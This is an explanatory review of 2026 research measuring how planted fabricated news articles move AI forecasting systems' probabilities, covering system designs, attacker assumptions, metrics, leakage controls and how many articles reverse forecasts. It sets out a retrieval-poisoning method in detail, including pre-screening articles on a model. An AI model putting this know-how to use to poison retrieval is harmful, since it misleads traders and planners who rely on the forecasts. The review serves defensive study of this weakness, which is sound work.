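# Measuring how cheaply planted articles can move an AI forecast

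## How forecasting systems use news and how planted articles reach them

An AI forecasting system is a language model, or several working together, that searches for news on a question about the future and returns a probability. The questions cover topics such as elections, sports, economic releases and share prices. A language model has no information about events after its training ends except the news it finds when it makes a forecast. Crawlers and commercial search services collect this news from thousands of sites, and almost anyone can publish a page for them to collect.

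A planted article is a fabricated news article published for a forecasting system to find. If the system treats the article as evidence, its probability changes, which affects anyone who trades or plans based on that probability. Two research groups measured the effect systematically in 2026, and both found that a single article can reverse many forecasts. How cheaply an attacker can do this depends on how the systems search and combine what they find.

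### From a question to a probability

In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) asked a forecasting system, "Will Tether be insolvent in 2025?" Tether is the company behind a dollar-pegged digital currency. The system uses a five-step design that Halawi and colleagues published in 2024.

The language model first writes search queries, five in Lu and Zhang's version, and the system adds the question itself as a sixth. The system then searches its archive with an embedding model, a small network that turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. It takes the 20 closest articles from the 60 days before the forecast date. The language model rates each article's relevance from 1 to 6, and the system keeps up to ten that score at least 4. The language model condenses these into bullet points, then reasons from them to a probability five separate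 times, with some randomness each time, and the system reports the median. When asked whether Tether would become insolvent, which it did not, the system answered 0.15. At the time, traders on a prediction market, where people buy and sell contracts on future events, put the chance at 0.09.

This 0.15 is a clean forecast, meaning the one the system gives when nobody has planted an article. To change it, a planted article has to get through the search and the relevance rating. Both steps select for being on topic without checking whether the text is true, and an article written with the question in mind will almost always be on topic. Taking the median of the five forecasts discards a stray answer, but it doesn't protect against a false premise in the bullet points, because all five forecasts start from them.

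### Systems with several agents

The leading systems search more widely than this. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Bridgewater AIA Labs, at the investment firm Bridgewater, built from several agents. Each agent is a run of the language model that chooses each new query based on what the previous one returned. The agents work independently and may read quite different things. A supervisor, which is another run of the model, then reviews their reasoning, identifies where they disagree, and searches for facts that might resolve the disagreements. Alur and colleagues adopted this design after a simpler one, in which a model read all the forecasts and named a final figure, gave too much weight to outliers and did worse than a plain average.

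The last stage is a statistical correction. Language models tend to hedge towards 0.5, so the system pushes the combined forecast *p* outwards. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, who rebuilt the system in order to attack it, used the formula

*p*^α / (*p*^α + (1 − *p*)^α), with α = √3.

The correction raises a combined forecast of 0.60 to about 0.67, and one of 0.85 to about 0.95. It can never carry a forecast across 0.5, but it exaggerates any lean in the agents' forecasts, including one caused by a planted article.

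The rebuilt version has 10 agents, each limited to six searches of five passages. The supervisor can run three more searches, and its forecast replaces the agents' average only when its confidence is high.

The Grok system from xAI is much simpler. xAI entered it in ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark for AI forecasts of future events. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds report in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that xAI gave an early version of its Grok 4.20 model the question and the usual Grok tools (web search, search of the social network X, and a Python interpreter), generated eight forecasts and averaged them. The system has no supervisor and applies no correction afterwards.

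Wide search gives a planted article more chances to turn up, since every agent words its queries differently. But each agent also reads more passages alongside the article. An agent in Zhang and Stadie's rebuilt systems sees about 22 passages, while their simplest forecasters see five. It is unclear from reasoning alone which effect matters more.

The rebuilt systems differ from the commercial products. Zhang and Stadie replaced the live web, and Grok's search of X, with a fixed archive. They left out code execution and chose values for settings that the vendors had not published. Stadie is also an author of the AIA report, though the paper takes both designs from their published descriptions.

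Cassi, a forecasting company, adds a step that neither system has. Bastani and colleagues explain that, on questions from prediction platforms, Cassi compares its forecast with the market price and has a language model review the forecast when the two disagree strongly. This step might catch some planted articles if traders had not believed the same story, but neither of the 2026 studies tested it.

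### Scoring forecasts, and the comparison with people

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score: the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, averaged over all questions. Lower is better. For the Tether forecast of 0.15:

- the event does not happen: (0.15 − 0)² = 0.0225
- the event happens: (0.15 − 1)² = 0.7225

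Forecasting systems can depend heavily on search. *Automated Oracle*, accelxr's survey of forecasting agents, reports that the AIA Forecaster scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it on a benchmark of live markets. Lower scores are better, so without search the system did worse than someone who answers 0.5 to every question, who would score 0.25.

AI forecasting systems with access to news are now about as good as the best people. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters from the forecasting platform Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). Their lead on the same measure was about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

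Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion in July 2026. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts behind that conclusion date from 2024. This is a fair objection, which the institute also lists as a caveat, but it does not apply to Wilson's result, where people and bots competed in the same season.

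Some of these forecasts already direct money. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that FutureSearch, a forecasting start-up, had a $100,000 portfolio on the prediction market Kalshi that traded when its AI's forecasts differed from the market's. In principle, anyone who could change those forecasts could also change the portfolio's trades.

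### An attacker who can only publish

Both 2026 studies assume an attacker who knows the question and wants to move the forecast up or down. The attacker cannot see or alter the model, its instructions, the search engine or the queries, and gets no feedback from the system. Their only means of influence is to publish articles where a crawler will pick them up. The possible places Lu and Zhang list are the attacker's own websites, content farms, imitations of news wires and platforms that host users' posts.

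The planted articles have to read as ordinary news. Lu and Zhang's articles never mention the forecasting question or a betting market. Zhang and Stadie's articles contain no forecast and no instructions to the model. The lack of instructions distinguishes this attack from prompt injection, where an attacker hides commands in text the model will read. A planted article reports an invented event, from which the system is meant to draw the conclusion itself.

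Earlier research on poisoning the texts that language models retrieve mostly gave the attacker more advantages, such as knowledge of the search engine, and aimed at one particular wrong answer to a factual question. A forecast is easier to attack in one respect, because the attacker doesn't need to produce a particular answer. Lu and Zhang point out that a shift of 0.2 would be useful to a market manipulator even if the forecast stayed on the same side of 0.5.

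In one respect, the test gives the attacker slightly more information than the description allows. Some of Lu and Zhang's runs push each forecast in the direction opposite to the clean forecast, which a real attacker would have to know or guess. Zhang and Stadie fixed every direction in advance. For prediction-market questions, they generally chose the side opposite to the market price, which anyone can look up.

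Planted articles have fooled people for years. The search services that deployed forecasting systems rely on include paid press-release wires alongside major newspapers. In September 2021, a fraudulent release on one such wire announced a partnership between Walmart and the cryptocurrency Litecoin, and Litecoin rose about 30% before Walmart denied the partnership, according to a Reuters report that Zhang and Stadie cite.

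In August 2026, a 21-year-old named Rahil Prakash used his own website to publish fabricated polls of the Los Angeles mayor's race and elections in Wisconsin and Nevada, under the name of a made-up company, Median Strategies. Several news organisations reported the numbers as real, and the mayor of Los Angeles, Karen Bass, whom the poll favoured, shared them on social media before the Los Angeles Times exposed the hoax. WYSO's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* reports that Prakash called it "a short-term social experiment" and denied betting on the races. Two people with knowledge of his account said Kalshi found no such trades by him, and the company said its markets barely reacted.

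WYSO reported no effect on an AI forecaster, so the episode is evidence about newsrooms, not forecasting systems. But it shows a route that neither study tested, because both put only the attacker's own articles into the archive. Once real outlets repeat a figure, a search can return it from several genuine publishers, and a system that looks for confirmation will find it in their articles.

### From five cases to two experiments

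The earliest test that Lu and Zhang cite is in FutureX, a live benchmark for forecasting agents from August 2025. FutureX gave AI research agents the address of a fake news site in five scenarios. Five cases can show that an agent may be fooled, but they are too few to estimate how often. Because the prompt included the address, the test also doesn't show whether the agent would have found the site by itself. A probing study from July 2026 put one fabricated article directly into the prompt and examined the resulting probabilities. It also skipped the search, because it was testing whether a model's written reasoning reflects what drives its answer. Lu and Zhang noted that even a September 2026 survey of AI forecasting agents had no section on attacks.

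In their own study that month, they put articles into a searchable archive and varied the number. Zhang and Stadie followed in November with newer models and the two rebuilt systems. In some tests they gave the model the article directly, and in others the system had to find it.

| | Lu and Zhang | Zhang and Stadie |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen2.5-7B (two configurations) and Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6, GLM-5.3 Flash, Grok 4.20, Claude Sonnet 5 |
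| Forecasting systems | The five-step design | Five that forecast once, one that takes the median of 8 runs, the AIA and Grok designs |
| Questions | 500 yes/no questions from ForecastBench, July 2024 to August 2025 | 183 on stock returns; 308 yes/no questions on sports, politics and economic releases |
| Archive | 17.4 million articles from 10,600 publishers | Nine two-week collections from 2026, each of 2,867 to 4,521 passages |

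Most of Lu and Zhang's questions come from the prediction market Polymarket, and only 15% of the events happened. Zhang and Stadie took their yes/no questions from ForecastBench, Polymarket and Kalshi. Their stock questions require a forecast of the percentage return over one or five days, so an attacker succeeds by changing the forecast's sign. The AIA and Grok designs ran on all 308 yes/no questions but only 100 of the stock questions, and on only 60 of those 100 in tests where they had to find the article themselves.

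Even without an attacker, the outcomes of past events used to test a system may already appear in its training data or in the articles it is given. Lu and Zhang used only questions from after their models' training, and they dated each article by when the crawler collected it, because the dates publishers declared ran from 1995 to 2029. Zhang and Stadie removed passages that gave away outcomes and asked each of their five models about roughly 20 events from after the forecast date. The models answered "unknown" every time.

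The models in Lu and Zhang's study are small, and they forecast badly even without interference. With search switched on, their Brier scores ranged from 0.184 to 0.250. Answering 15% to every question would have scored 0.127, and market prices scored 0.074. For the basic Qwen configuration, search worsened the score from 0.159 to 0.250. A system that real news already misleads may be unusually easy to mislead with invented news, so the effects Lu and Zhang found would not necessarily be as large in the systems people pay for.

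Zhang and Stadie's models are closer to those, but their archive holds only a few thousand passages, so a planted article faces far less competition than it would on the open web. The vendors' own search engines may also rank it quite differently. Zhang and Stadie say that their retrieval rates describe search behaviour on that archive. They did not test on the live web because that would have meant publishing fabricated financial news.

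## Measuring how far a planted article moves a forecast

To measure the effect of a planted article, a tester runs the same forecasting system on the same question with and without the article and compares the two forecasts. Lu and Zhang mostly report how far the forecasts moved, while Zhang and Stadie mostly report how many changed sides, and the same effect can look mild or severe depending on which measure is used. Some of the change would happen without an attack, because a language model rarely gives exactly the same answer twice and because any extra article on the topic may affect a forecast.

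### Shifts, reversals and changed decisions

Let *p*₀ be the clean forecast, *p*₁ the attacked forecast, and *d* the attacker's direction, +1 for up and −1 for down. Then

shift = *d* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀).

In the Tether example, five planted articles raised the forecast from 0.15 to 0.95, a shift of +0.80. Another of Lu and Zhang's questions asked whether Denis Villeneuve's next film would be related to *Dune*. There the attacker wanted a lower forecast, and the articles reduced it from 0.95 to 0.15. Multiplying this change of −0.80 by *d* also gives a shift of +0.80, so a tester can average attacks in both directions. Both shifts are among the largest in the study. In the basic Qwen system, the average shift for five articles pushing upwards was 0.215.

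The mean shift doesn't show how movement is distributed across forecasts. A mean shift of 0.2 could come from every forecast moving by 0.2, or from a quarter of them moving by 0.8 while the rest don't move. Forecasts also differ in how far they can move. One that starts at 0.9 can rise by at most 0.1, however convincing the article is.

The reversal rate looks only at forecasts that opposed the attacker to begin with:

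reversal rate = opposed forecasts that end on the attacker's side / all opposed forecasts.

Zhang and Stadie give the name amplification to the matching rate for forecasts that already agreed with the attacker:

amplification = agreeing forecasts that stay on the attacker's side / all agreeing forecasts.

A forecast that stays on the same side counts as amplified even if it weakens, for example from 0.80 to 0.55. On stock questions, amplification was 90% with a planted article, but 83% of forecasts also stayed on the same side when Zhang and Stadie ran the system again without one, so most of the 90% is not due to the article.

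Their third rate, the decision flip, is the share of all forecasts that change enough to lead a user to a different decision. On yes/no questions, this means the forecast crosses 0.5. On stock questions, the decision can be up, down, or no call, which applies when the predicted move is too small to act on. For a five-day forecast of a single stock, the threshold is 1.5%. One rebuilt system forecast a 1.4% rise for Disney, then a 2.4% fall after finding an article about an invented regulatory fine. The decision changed from no call to down, and the change also counted as a reversal because the sign changed.

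A tester can measure decision flips without specifying which way an attacker wants the forecast to move, so the measure also works for genuine articles. But it includes forecasts that moved against the attacker, and it depends on the tester's choice of threshold. Zhang and Stadie recomputed their results with the thresholds halved and doubled and reached the same conclusions.

The measured effect of a planted article depends heavily on which forecasts are counted. In the forced test, four models produced 1,232 forecasts on the 308 yes/no questions, and 828 of these started on the side opposite the attacker's. The planted article reversed 74% of the 828, or about 613 forecasts. About 5% of the other 404, or 20 forecasts, left the attacker's side. Together these reversals make up 51% of all 1,232 forecasts, close to the 52% decision-flip rate that Zhang and Stadie report. The 74% figure covers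 only the forecasts an attacker would want to change, while 52% is closer to what a user would experience across all questions.

A reversal can also be tiny. A move from 0.49 to 0.51 counts as a reversal, but a much larger move from 0.05 to 0.45 does not. If repeated runs of a system scatter around 0.48 with a standard deviation of 0.04, about three in ten will land above 0.5 without any attack. Almost none would if they scattered around 0.30 with the same standard deviation. A set of questions with many clean forecasts near 0.5 will therefore easily produce a high reversal rate.

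Even a slight shift can reverse a small forecast on stock questions, where the dividing line is zero and most clean forecasts are small. On 80 questions, Zhang and Stadie's eight-run system made no call 62% of the time. To test whether small forecasts explained the reversals, they looked at 83 questions where the clean forecast opposed the article and was large enough to act on. One planted article reversed 76% of these, compared with 82% of all opposed stock forecasts, so small starting forecasts explain only a little of the effect.

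A signed measure can miss an attack. Zhang and Stadie also planted pairs of articles that argued in opposite directions. For Texas Instruments, one system's clean forecast was +0.6%. With both articles present, it forecast +4.0% when the good news came first and −6.5% when the bad news came first. Over many such cases, the average shift could be close to zero even though individual forecasts changed a lot. Across 41 questions, the share with no call fell from 68% to 31%, so contradictory reports made the forecasts more definite, a change that only measures that ignore direction would detect.

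### Points and odds

People usually state a shift in points, or hundredths of a probability, but the same number of points can mean very different things. Moves from 0.50 to 0.63 and from 0.02 to 0.15 are both 13 points. The first raises an event from an even chance to somewhat more likely than not, while the second raises it from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 7.

The difference is visible in an event's odds. If the event has probability *p*, its odds are *p* / (1 − *p*), the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

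| Forecast | Change in points | Odds before | Odds after | Odds multiplied by | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.63 | 13 | 1.00 | 1.70 | 1.7 | 0.53 |
| 0.02 to 0.15 | 13 | 0.020 | 0.176 | 8.6 | 2.16 |
| 0.15 to 0.95 (Tether) | 80 | 0.176 | 19.0 | 108 | 4.68 |

Odds are the natural unit for evidence because, under Bayes' rule, a piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, whatever the starting forecast. This ratio is the probability of the evidence if the event is going to happen, divided by its probability if the event is not. If a system treats an article as worth a factor of three, the article moves a forecast of 0.50 to 0.75 but a forecast of 0.02 only to about 0.06. The article has the same weight in both cases, but the first shift is more than six times as large in percentage points.

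*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) describes a system, AuditForecast, that explicitly works this way. It estimates a base probability, then multiplies the odds by a factor for each further piece of evidence. To forecast whether Apple's shares would close above $300 the next session, it started from a probability of 0.236, or odds of 0.308. It applied factors of 0.85 for weak index futures, 0.78 for the shares' recent failures to hold above $300, and 1.12 for good company results. The resulting odds were 0.229, or a probability of 0.19.

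The largest factor in the paper's three worked examples is 1.6, for having the better starting pitcher in a baseball game. Multiplying the odds by 108, as the five Tether articles did, would take about ten independent pieces of evidence of that strength. The comparison is rough because the systems and questions differ, but it shows how far the articles moved the Qwen model's forecast.

The measured effect also depends on whether a tester uses the forecast from before or after a system's final adjustment. The AIA Forecaster's final correction multiplies the log-odds by √3 (about 1.73). If planted articles move the agents' average from 0.50 to 0.63, a shift of 13 percentage points, the published forecast moves from 0.50 to 0.72, a shift of 22 points.

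Points are still useful because a prediction-market contract pays $1 if the event happens, so a forecast that is 13 points too high overvalues the contract by 13 cents, whatever the clean forecast was. Log-odds can also exaggerate small changes near 0 and 1. A change from 0.01 to 0.001 divides the odds by about ten, though it may only reflect rounding. The most informative report would give the clean forecasts and the shift in both points and log-odds. Lu and Zhang each report average shifts in points, and neither study reports odds, so their averages depend partly on the clean forecasts.

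### An archive that contains no news from the future

The clean and attacked runs need the same real news. Otherwise, the measured effect of the planted article would include the effect of any real story that appeared between the runs. Using a frozen archive for both runs prevents this and lets other testers replay the attack.

A tester can measure a shift in a forecast without knowing the outcome, so the questions could still be open. Both studies used questions with known outcomes because they also measured accuracy. Using such questions adds a problem, because the archive must exclude everything published after the forecast date.

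Many researchers have relied on a search engine's date filter to do this. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested the filters on about 390 resolved questions from Metaculus. For 71% of the questions, Google returned at least one page with major information from after the cutoff, and for 41% it returned a page that gave away the answer. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 81% and 55%. Later information got in by four main routes:

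- Publishers update old pages. A missile database from 2017 listed launches up to 2023.
- Sidebars show current headlines. A 2016 article carried a link about a North Korean missile launch in December 2023.
- Page dates can be wrong. A page marked as last updated in 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
- Missing events can reveal an outcome. A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which answered the question of whether there would be one by 2024.

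El Lahib and colleagues then tested a language model on 93 questions. Its Brier score was 0.242 with pages free of later information and 0.108 with leaking pages, which strongly hinted at the outcome or gave it away, although the model's forecasting ability was the same in both cases.

If reports of the outcome leak into a test of planted articles, they would probably make a system look more resistant than it is. The forecast without the planted article would already be close to the true outcome, and the planted article would have to compete with a report of what actually happened, which doesn't yet exist in a real attack.

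Removing pages that mention later events is not quite enough, because the search engine ranks even old pages using what people came to care about later. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, searched for "wuhan" with results limited to dates before December 2018 and got prominent results about the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only with the pandemic. Paleka and colleagues suggest using simple keyword search or older embedding models, though these may find worse articles.

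The choice of questions can leak the answer too. Suppose a test run in 2025 asks whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could only have been settled by 2025 if the answer was no. A hint like this affects the clean and attacked runs equally, so it can't create a shift by itself, but it may make the clean forecast unusually hard to move.

Finally, the model may remember the outcome. Zhang, Chen and Stadie argue in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) that telling a model to ignore later events doesn't work, because models can't reliably judge when a piece of their knowledge dates from. Asking a model what it knows is also an imperfect check. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023, and it replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When they told it that its knowledge ran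 to November 2023, it gave the correct date and place. They add that it might have guessed, since newspapers had already discussed the visit in October.

Some testers combine several protections against leaks. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) filters search results by date, has a language model check the remaining results for leaks, limits the dates of the information that other tools can return, and blocks the sites that publish the outcomes.

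Lu and Zhang's crawl-date rule is simpler and blocks most of these routes. The crawler saved each page as it looked on that day, so later edits and sidebars are excluded. They checked 10,000 retrieved articles and found none from after the cutoff. As an extra check for memorized outcomes, Zhang and Stadie asked their models about 18 of the yes/no questions without giving them any news. Three models recalled none of the outcomes. Grok 4.20 recalled one, though that outcome was also the market favourite.

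### Choosing the questions and checking the articles

The tester first has to decide which questions to attack and in which direction. In four of their five collections of yes/no questions, Zhang and Stadie used only markets priced between 0.05 and 0.95, and they limited the share priced below 0.15 or above 0.85. They chose the attacker's direction at random when the price was near 0.5. Lu and Zhang included questions where traders put the chance at 1% or less. The two studies' reversal rates would therefore not be directly comparable even if both had used the same models.

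The articles also need checking, since an invented event may turn out to be real or an article may accidentally support the wrong side. Zhang and Stadie checked that each article read like genuine news from the same period, searched the web for any report of the invented event, and had an author read it. For one group of yes/no questions, 188 of 230 articles passed. Zhang and Stadie later found four mistakes among the 188, including one article that stated the opposite outcome to the one the attacker wanted. Leaving out the four changed the pooled rates by less than one point.

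Zhang and Stadie also required each stock article to move a separate screening model's forecast in the intended direction before they included it in the test. The 82% reversal rate for stocks therefore covers only articles that had already worked on one model. It is a reasonable estimate for an attacker who tests articles before publishing them, but a first draft would presumably do worse. For yes/no questions, Zhang and Stadie recorded the result of this check but kept the articles that failed it, because in a pilot the check had rejected articles that did move the systems under test.

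### What changes without an attack

A second clean run shows how much forecasts vary without a planted article. In Lu and Zhang's basic Qwen system, a re-run moved forecasts by 0.06 on average and moved 12% of them across 0.5. Because a re-run raises some forecasts and lowers others, the changes largely cancel in an average shift. They don't cancel in a reversal rate, which counts every forecast that crosses 0.5 to the attacker's side by chance as a success for the attacker.

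Other systems vary by similar amounts. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* reports that AuditForecast, running on GPT-5.4, had an average standard deviation of 0.041 over five runs on each of 50 questions. If the variation is roughly normal, two runs would differ by about 0.046 on average. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), research agents received identical data and had to reach a yes/no conclusion. Two runs disagreed 12%, 15% or 20% of the time, depending on the model.

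A smaller model in the same paper, Qwen3-32B, was much less consistent. Its three runs all agreed on only 15% of one set of samples, compared with at least 70% for the other models. A tester therefore has to measure the noise floor separately for each system.

A re-run doesn't show what happens when a system reads an additional document. For that, Lu and Zhang wrote placebo articles, which were meant to cover the topic evenly. Five of them raised the basic Qwen system's forecasts by 0.036 on average. Small models in this study gave higher probabilities when they had more articles to read, whatever the articles contained. The net shift removes this effect:

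| System | Direction | Raw shift | Change from placebo | Net shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, basic | up | 0.215 | +0.036 | 0.179 |
| Qwen, basic | down | 0.097 | +0.036 | 0.133 |
| Qwen, cautious | up | 0.290 | +0.070 | 0.221 |
| Qwen, cautious | down | 0.077 | +0.070 | 0.147 |
| Hermes | up | 0.157 | +0.029 | 0.127 |

The cautious version of Qwen has instructions to rely more on base rates and keeps fewer articles. The placebo correction subtracts the placebo effect from the raw shift for upward attacks and adds it for downward attacks, because downward articles first had to overcome the upward push that any five articles would have given. Pushing the basic system up looks more than twice as easy as pushing it down before this correction, but the gap is much smaller afterward.

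The correction is even larger when the tester chooses the direction after seeing the clean forecast. When Lu and Zhang pushed the basic system's forecasts towards the opposite side of 0.5, the raw shift was 0.286 and the net shift 0.195, a difference of 0.091. A likely reason is that balanced articles pull forecasts towards the middle. Chance also contributes, because a clean forecast that came out unusually low tends to be higher on the next run, and the tester has chosen to push low forecasts up. One remedy would be to choose the direction from one clean run and use a second as the baseline.

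Lu and Zhang's placebo was not always neutral. Their example for the Tether question reports subpoenas from regulators and a shortfall of nearly $1 billion in Tether's reserves, which most readers would take as a sign that the company was in trouble. Subtracting the effect of such an article would understate the planted articles' effect. If many placebos were like this one, some of the upward push would come from their content, not from the number of articles.

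Zhang and Stadie used real articles as a control, so they did not have to write something neutral. They took an article that the system had not already found, from the same two weeks, and put it where the planted article would go. The table shows the share of decisions that changed.

| What the tester changed | Stock questions | Yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|
| No new article in the context | 18% | 7% |
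| A genuine article | 22% | 17% |
| A planted article | 64% | 52% |

On stocks, the planted article also moved the forecast farther than the genuine one, by a median of 1.0 percentage points of return compared with 0.2. Of the stock forecasts that the planted article opposed, 82% reversed when the article was included and 17% reversed in a clean re-run.

For stocks, adding a new document probably accounts for less than a third of the effect. Zhang and Stadie conclude that it accounts for about a third, because 22% is about a third of 64%. But a plain re-run changed 18% of decisions in a separate set of 100 questions, so most of the 22% may be noise. On yes/no questions, the genuine article had a clear effect, raising the rate about ten points above the rate with no new article.

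Neither control shows whether the systems react too strongly. If Tether had really filed for bankruptcy, as one planted article claimed, a forecast of 0.95 would have been reasonable. A system that ignored all surprising news would have a shift of zero but would forecast poorly. The ordinary news in Zhang and Stadie's control was rarely as dramatic as an invented lawsuit or fine, so a better comparison would use real articles about events of similar importance. If those moved forecasts just as far, the systems would be weighing news sensibly and failing only to check whether it was true.

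### Forced and natural-retrieval tests

In Zhang and Stadie's forced test, a simple forecaster reads the planted article first, followed by the four best matches from the real archive. This shows how the model responds once it has the article. In the natural-retrieval test, the article goes into the archive and the system has to find it, so the result shows how often the whole attack works, including the search. Lu and Zhang used only natural retrieval.

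The result of a natural-retrieval test combines three quantities:

observed reversal rate = exposure × reversal rate when the article is read + (1 − exposure) × noise floor.

One of Zhang and Stadie's simple forecasters found the planted stock article in 15% of runs. When it found the article, 76% of opposed forecasts reversed, and when it didn't, 20% reversed. The formula gives an overall reversal rate of 0.15 × 0.76 + 0.85 × 0.20, or about 28%. Of these 28 percentage points, 17 come from runs in which the forecaster didn't find the article.

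Two systems can therefore have the same reversal rate for different reasons, so equal rates don't show that they are equally vulnerable. On 60 stock questions, this simple forecaster and the rebuilt AIA Forecaster both reversed 33% of opposed forecasts under natural retrieval. The simple forecaster found the article in 17% of runs, so most of its reversals were noise. The AIA Forecaster found it in 88%, so most of its reversals were due to the article. Better search would make the simple forecaster much easier to attack but would add little to the AIA Forecaster's exposure.

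A forced test is better for comparing models because every model gets the same text. It is pessimistic about the whole system because it assumes that the search always finds the article and ranks it first. A natural-retrieval test is closer to what an attacker would achieve, but its result applies only to the archive and search method used.

### How many independent results a test contains

Zhang and Stadie's 82% reversal rate on stocks comes from 1,440 forecasts, but these cover only 163 questions, which they ran through five systems and three models. All the forecasts on one question share the same planted article and the same real news, so an unusually convincing article will reverse most of them. Treating the forecasts as independent would give a margin of error of about two points either way. Zhang and Stadie instead resampled whole questions, which gives a 95% interval of 77.9% to 86.1%,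 about twice as wide.

The difference can be larger. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that the standard error for a reading test with many questions per passage tripled when the calculation grouped questions by passage.

Running each question several times reduces noise, but only up to a point. In Miller's notation, with *n* questions and *K* runs of each, the variance of the average is

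(variance between questions + run-to-run variance / *K*) / *n*.

More runs shrink only the second term. In his example, going from one run to two cuts the variance by a third, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. After a few repeats, adding questions helps more. He also recommends comparing two systems question by question, which removes the variation caused by some questions being harder than others. The shift already removes this variation because it subtracts the clean forecast on the same question.

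Miller advises against making every run give the same result by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are. A model that answers yes 60% of the time at its normal setting could answer yes every time at the lowest one, so the tester would be measuring a different system from the one people use.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes two further checks that would suit a test of planted articles. The first compares two samples from the same model, where the method should find no effect. For the second, the tester decides in advance how small a difference must be to count as no difference. Without that limit, a tester who finds no significant shift can't tell whether the article had little effect or the test was too small to detect one.

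### What an archive leaves out

Both groups kept their planted articles off the internet. Lu and Zhang added theirs to a local copy of the archive and did not release the altered version. They also notified the maintainers of the open forecasting software they had used. Zhang and Stadie offer their articles only to researchers who sign a use agreement.

A live test would affect people who had not agreed to take part. Readers might believe a false report about a company or an election, traders might act on it, and other forecasting systems might collect it. Deleting the page afterwards would not remove the copies. The results would also be harder to interpret, because the real news changes by the hour. The tester would have to run the clean and attacked versions of the forecast at the same moment and hide the planted page from the clean one.

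Without live tests, nobody knows how often a planted article would reach a real system. Lu and Zhang note that a crawler may miss the article or collect it late. If the crawler picked up one article in four, an attacker would have to publish four times as many to get the same number into the archive, so a cost curve from a frozen archive would understate the attacker's cost by a factor of four. A delay of a few days could defeat an attack on a question that closes tomorrow.

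An archive also leaves out how people would react to the planted article. Disney could deny an invented fine within hours, and a system searching the next day might find both the article and the denial. In Zhang and Stadie's example, the article and the forecast were on the same day, so there was no time for a denial. Real newspapers might also repeat the story, which would make the attack stronger.

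Testers could measure part of this without publishing anything false. They could put accurate articles on a new website and record how long the search services behind forecasting systems take to find them, and how often the forecasting systems then retrieve them. This test, which neither study tried, would supply the missing exposure figure for an unknown publisher, but it would not show how a system responds to a fabricated story.

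## How many articles it takes

In Lu and Zhang's tests, one planted article reversed more than half of the forecasts that contradicted it, and ten articles reversed almost 90%. Zhang and Stadie reversed an even larger share with a single article, but adding near-copies of it barely increased that share. The number of articles an attacker needs depends heavily on the model and on how much the extra articles differ from the first.

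### From one article to ten

Lu and Zhang planted one, three, five or ten articles per question to push their basic Qwen system's forecasts upwards. The reversal rates cover only forecasts that started below 0.5.

| Planted articles | Reversal rate | Average shift | Shift on a fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 70% | graph only | 0.20 |
| 5 | 74% | 0.215 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 89% | 0.27 | 0.27 |

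Lu and Zhang describe the returns as roughly logarithmic, which means that each doubling of the number of articles adds about the same amount. The last column comes from a simple curve of this kind through the first and last observed shifts:

shift = 0.13 + 0.14 × log₁₀(*k*),

where *k* is the number of planted articles. Each doubling adds about 0.04. Five articles is the only other point with a stated shift, so it is the only check on the curve. The curve gives 0.23 there, at the upper edge of the 95% interval around the observed 0.215.

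An attacker would start from the shift they want and work out the number of articles. Rearranging the formula gives

*k* = 10^((shift − 0.13) / 0.14).

On the fitted curve, a shift of 0.20 takes about 3.2 articles and a shift of 0.25 takes about seven. The curve is slightly above the observed shift at five articles, so it may understate the number needed. Interpolating between the observed shifts for one and five articles gives 3.8 articles for a shift of 0.20, so three to four is a reasonable estimate for this system.

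The formula gives about 16 articles for a shift of 0.30, but it is unreliable beyond ten because the system keeps at most ten articles per question. Once most of those are planted, additional planted articles mainly replace each other.

These shifts also include the placebo effect of 0.036. The placebo articles moved 30% of the eligible forecasts above 0.5. Five planted articles reversed 74%, which is 44 percentage points more than the placebo. Lu and Zhang ran the placebo only with five articles. If the placebo effect were the same for any number of articles, a net shift of 0.20 would take about six planted articles instead of three or four. The number needed may be higher, because the average forecast in clean runs rose from 0.20 with no articles to 0.46 with three to five.

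The curve covers only attacks meant to raise the forecast. Before the placebo correction, five articles meant to lower the basic system's forecast moved it less than a single article meant to raise it.

A better forecaster might also have a quite different curve. The basic Qwen system's clean Brier score was worse than that of a constant 15% forecast, and its average clean forecast was 0.49. If many of its forecasts were near the middle, modest shifts would have been enough to move them across 0.5. The 56% reversal rate for one article is good evidence that the attack works on this system, but weak evidence of how many articles it would take to reverse a well-calibrated system's forecasts.

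### The balance of planted and real news

The same number of planted articles shifts a forecast more when there is little other news. With five planted articles per question, about four of the ten articles the basic Qwen system kept were planted. On questions where planted articles made up at least three quarters of what it kept, the average shift was 0.39, well above the average with ten planted articles. Since Lu and Zhang had planted only five, the system must have kept at most one real article on each of those questions.

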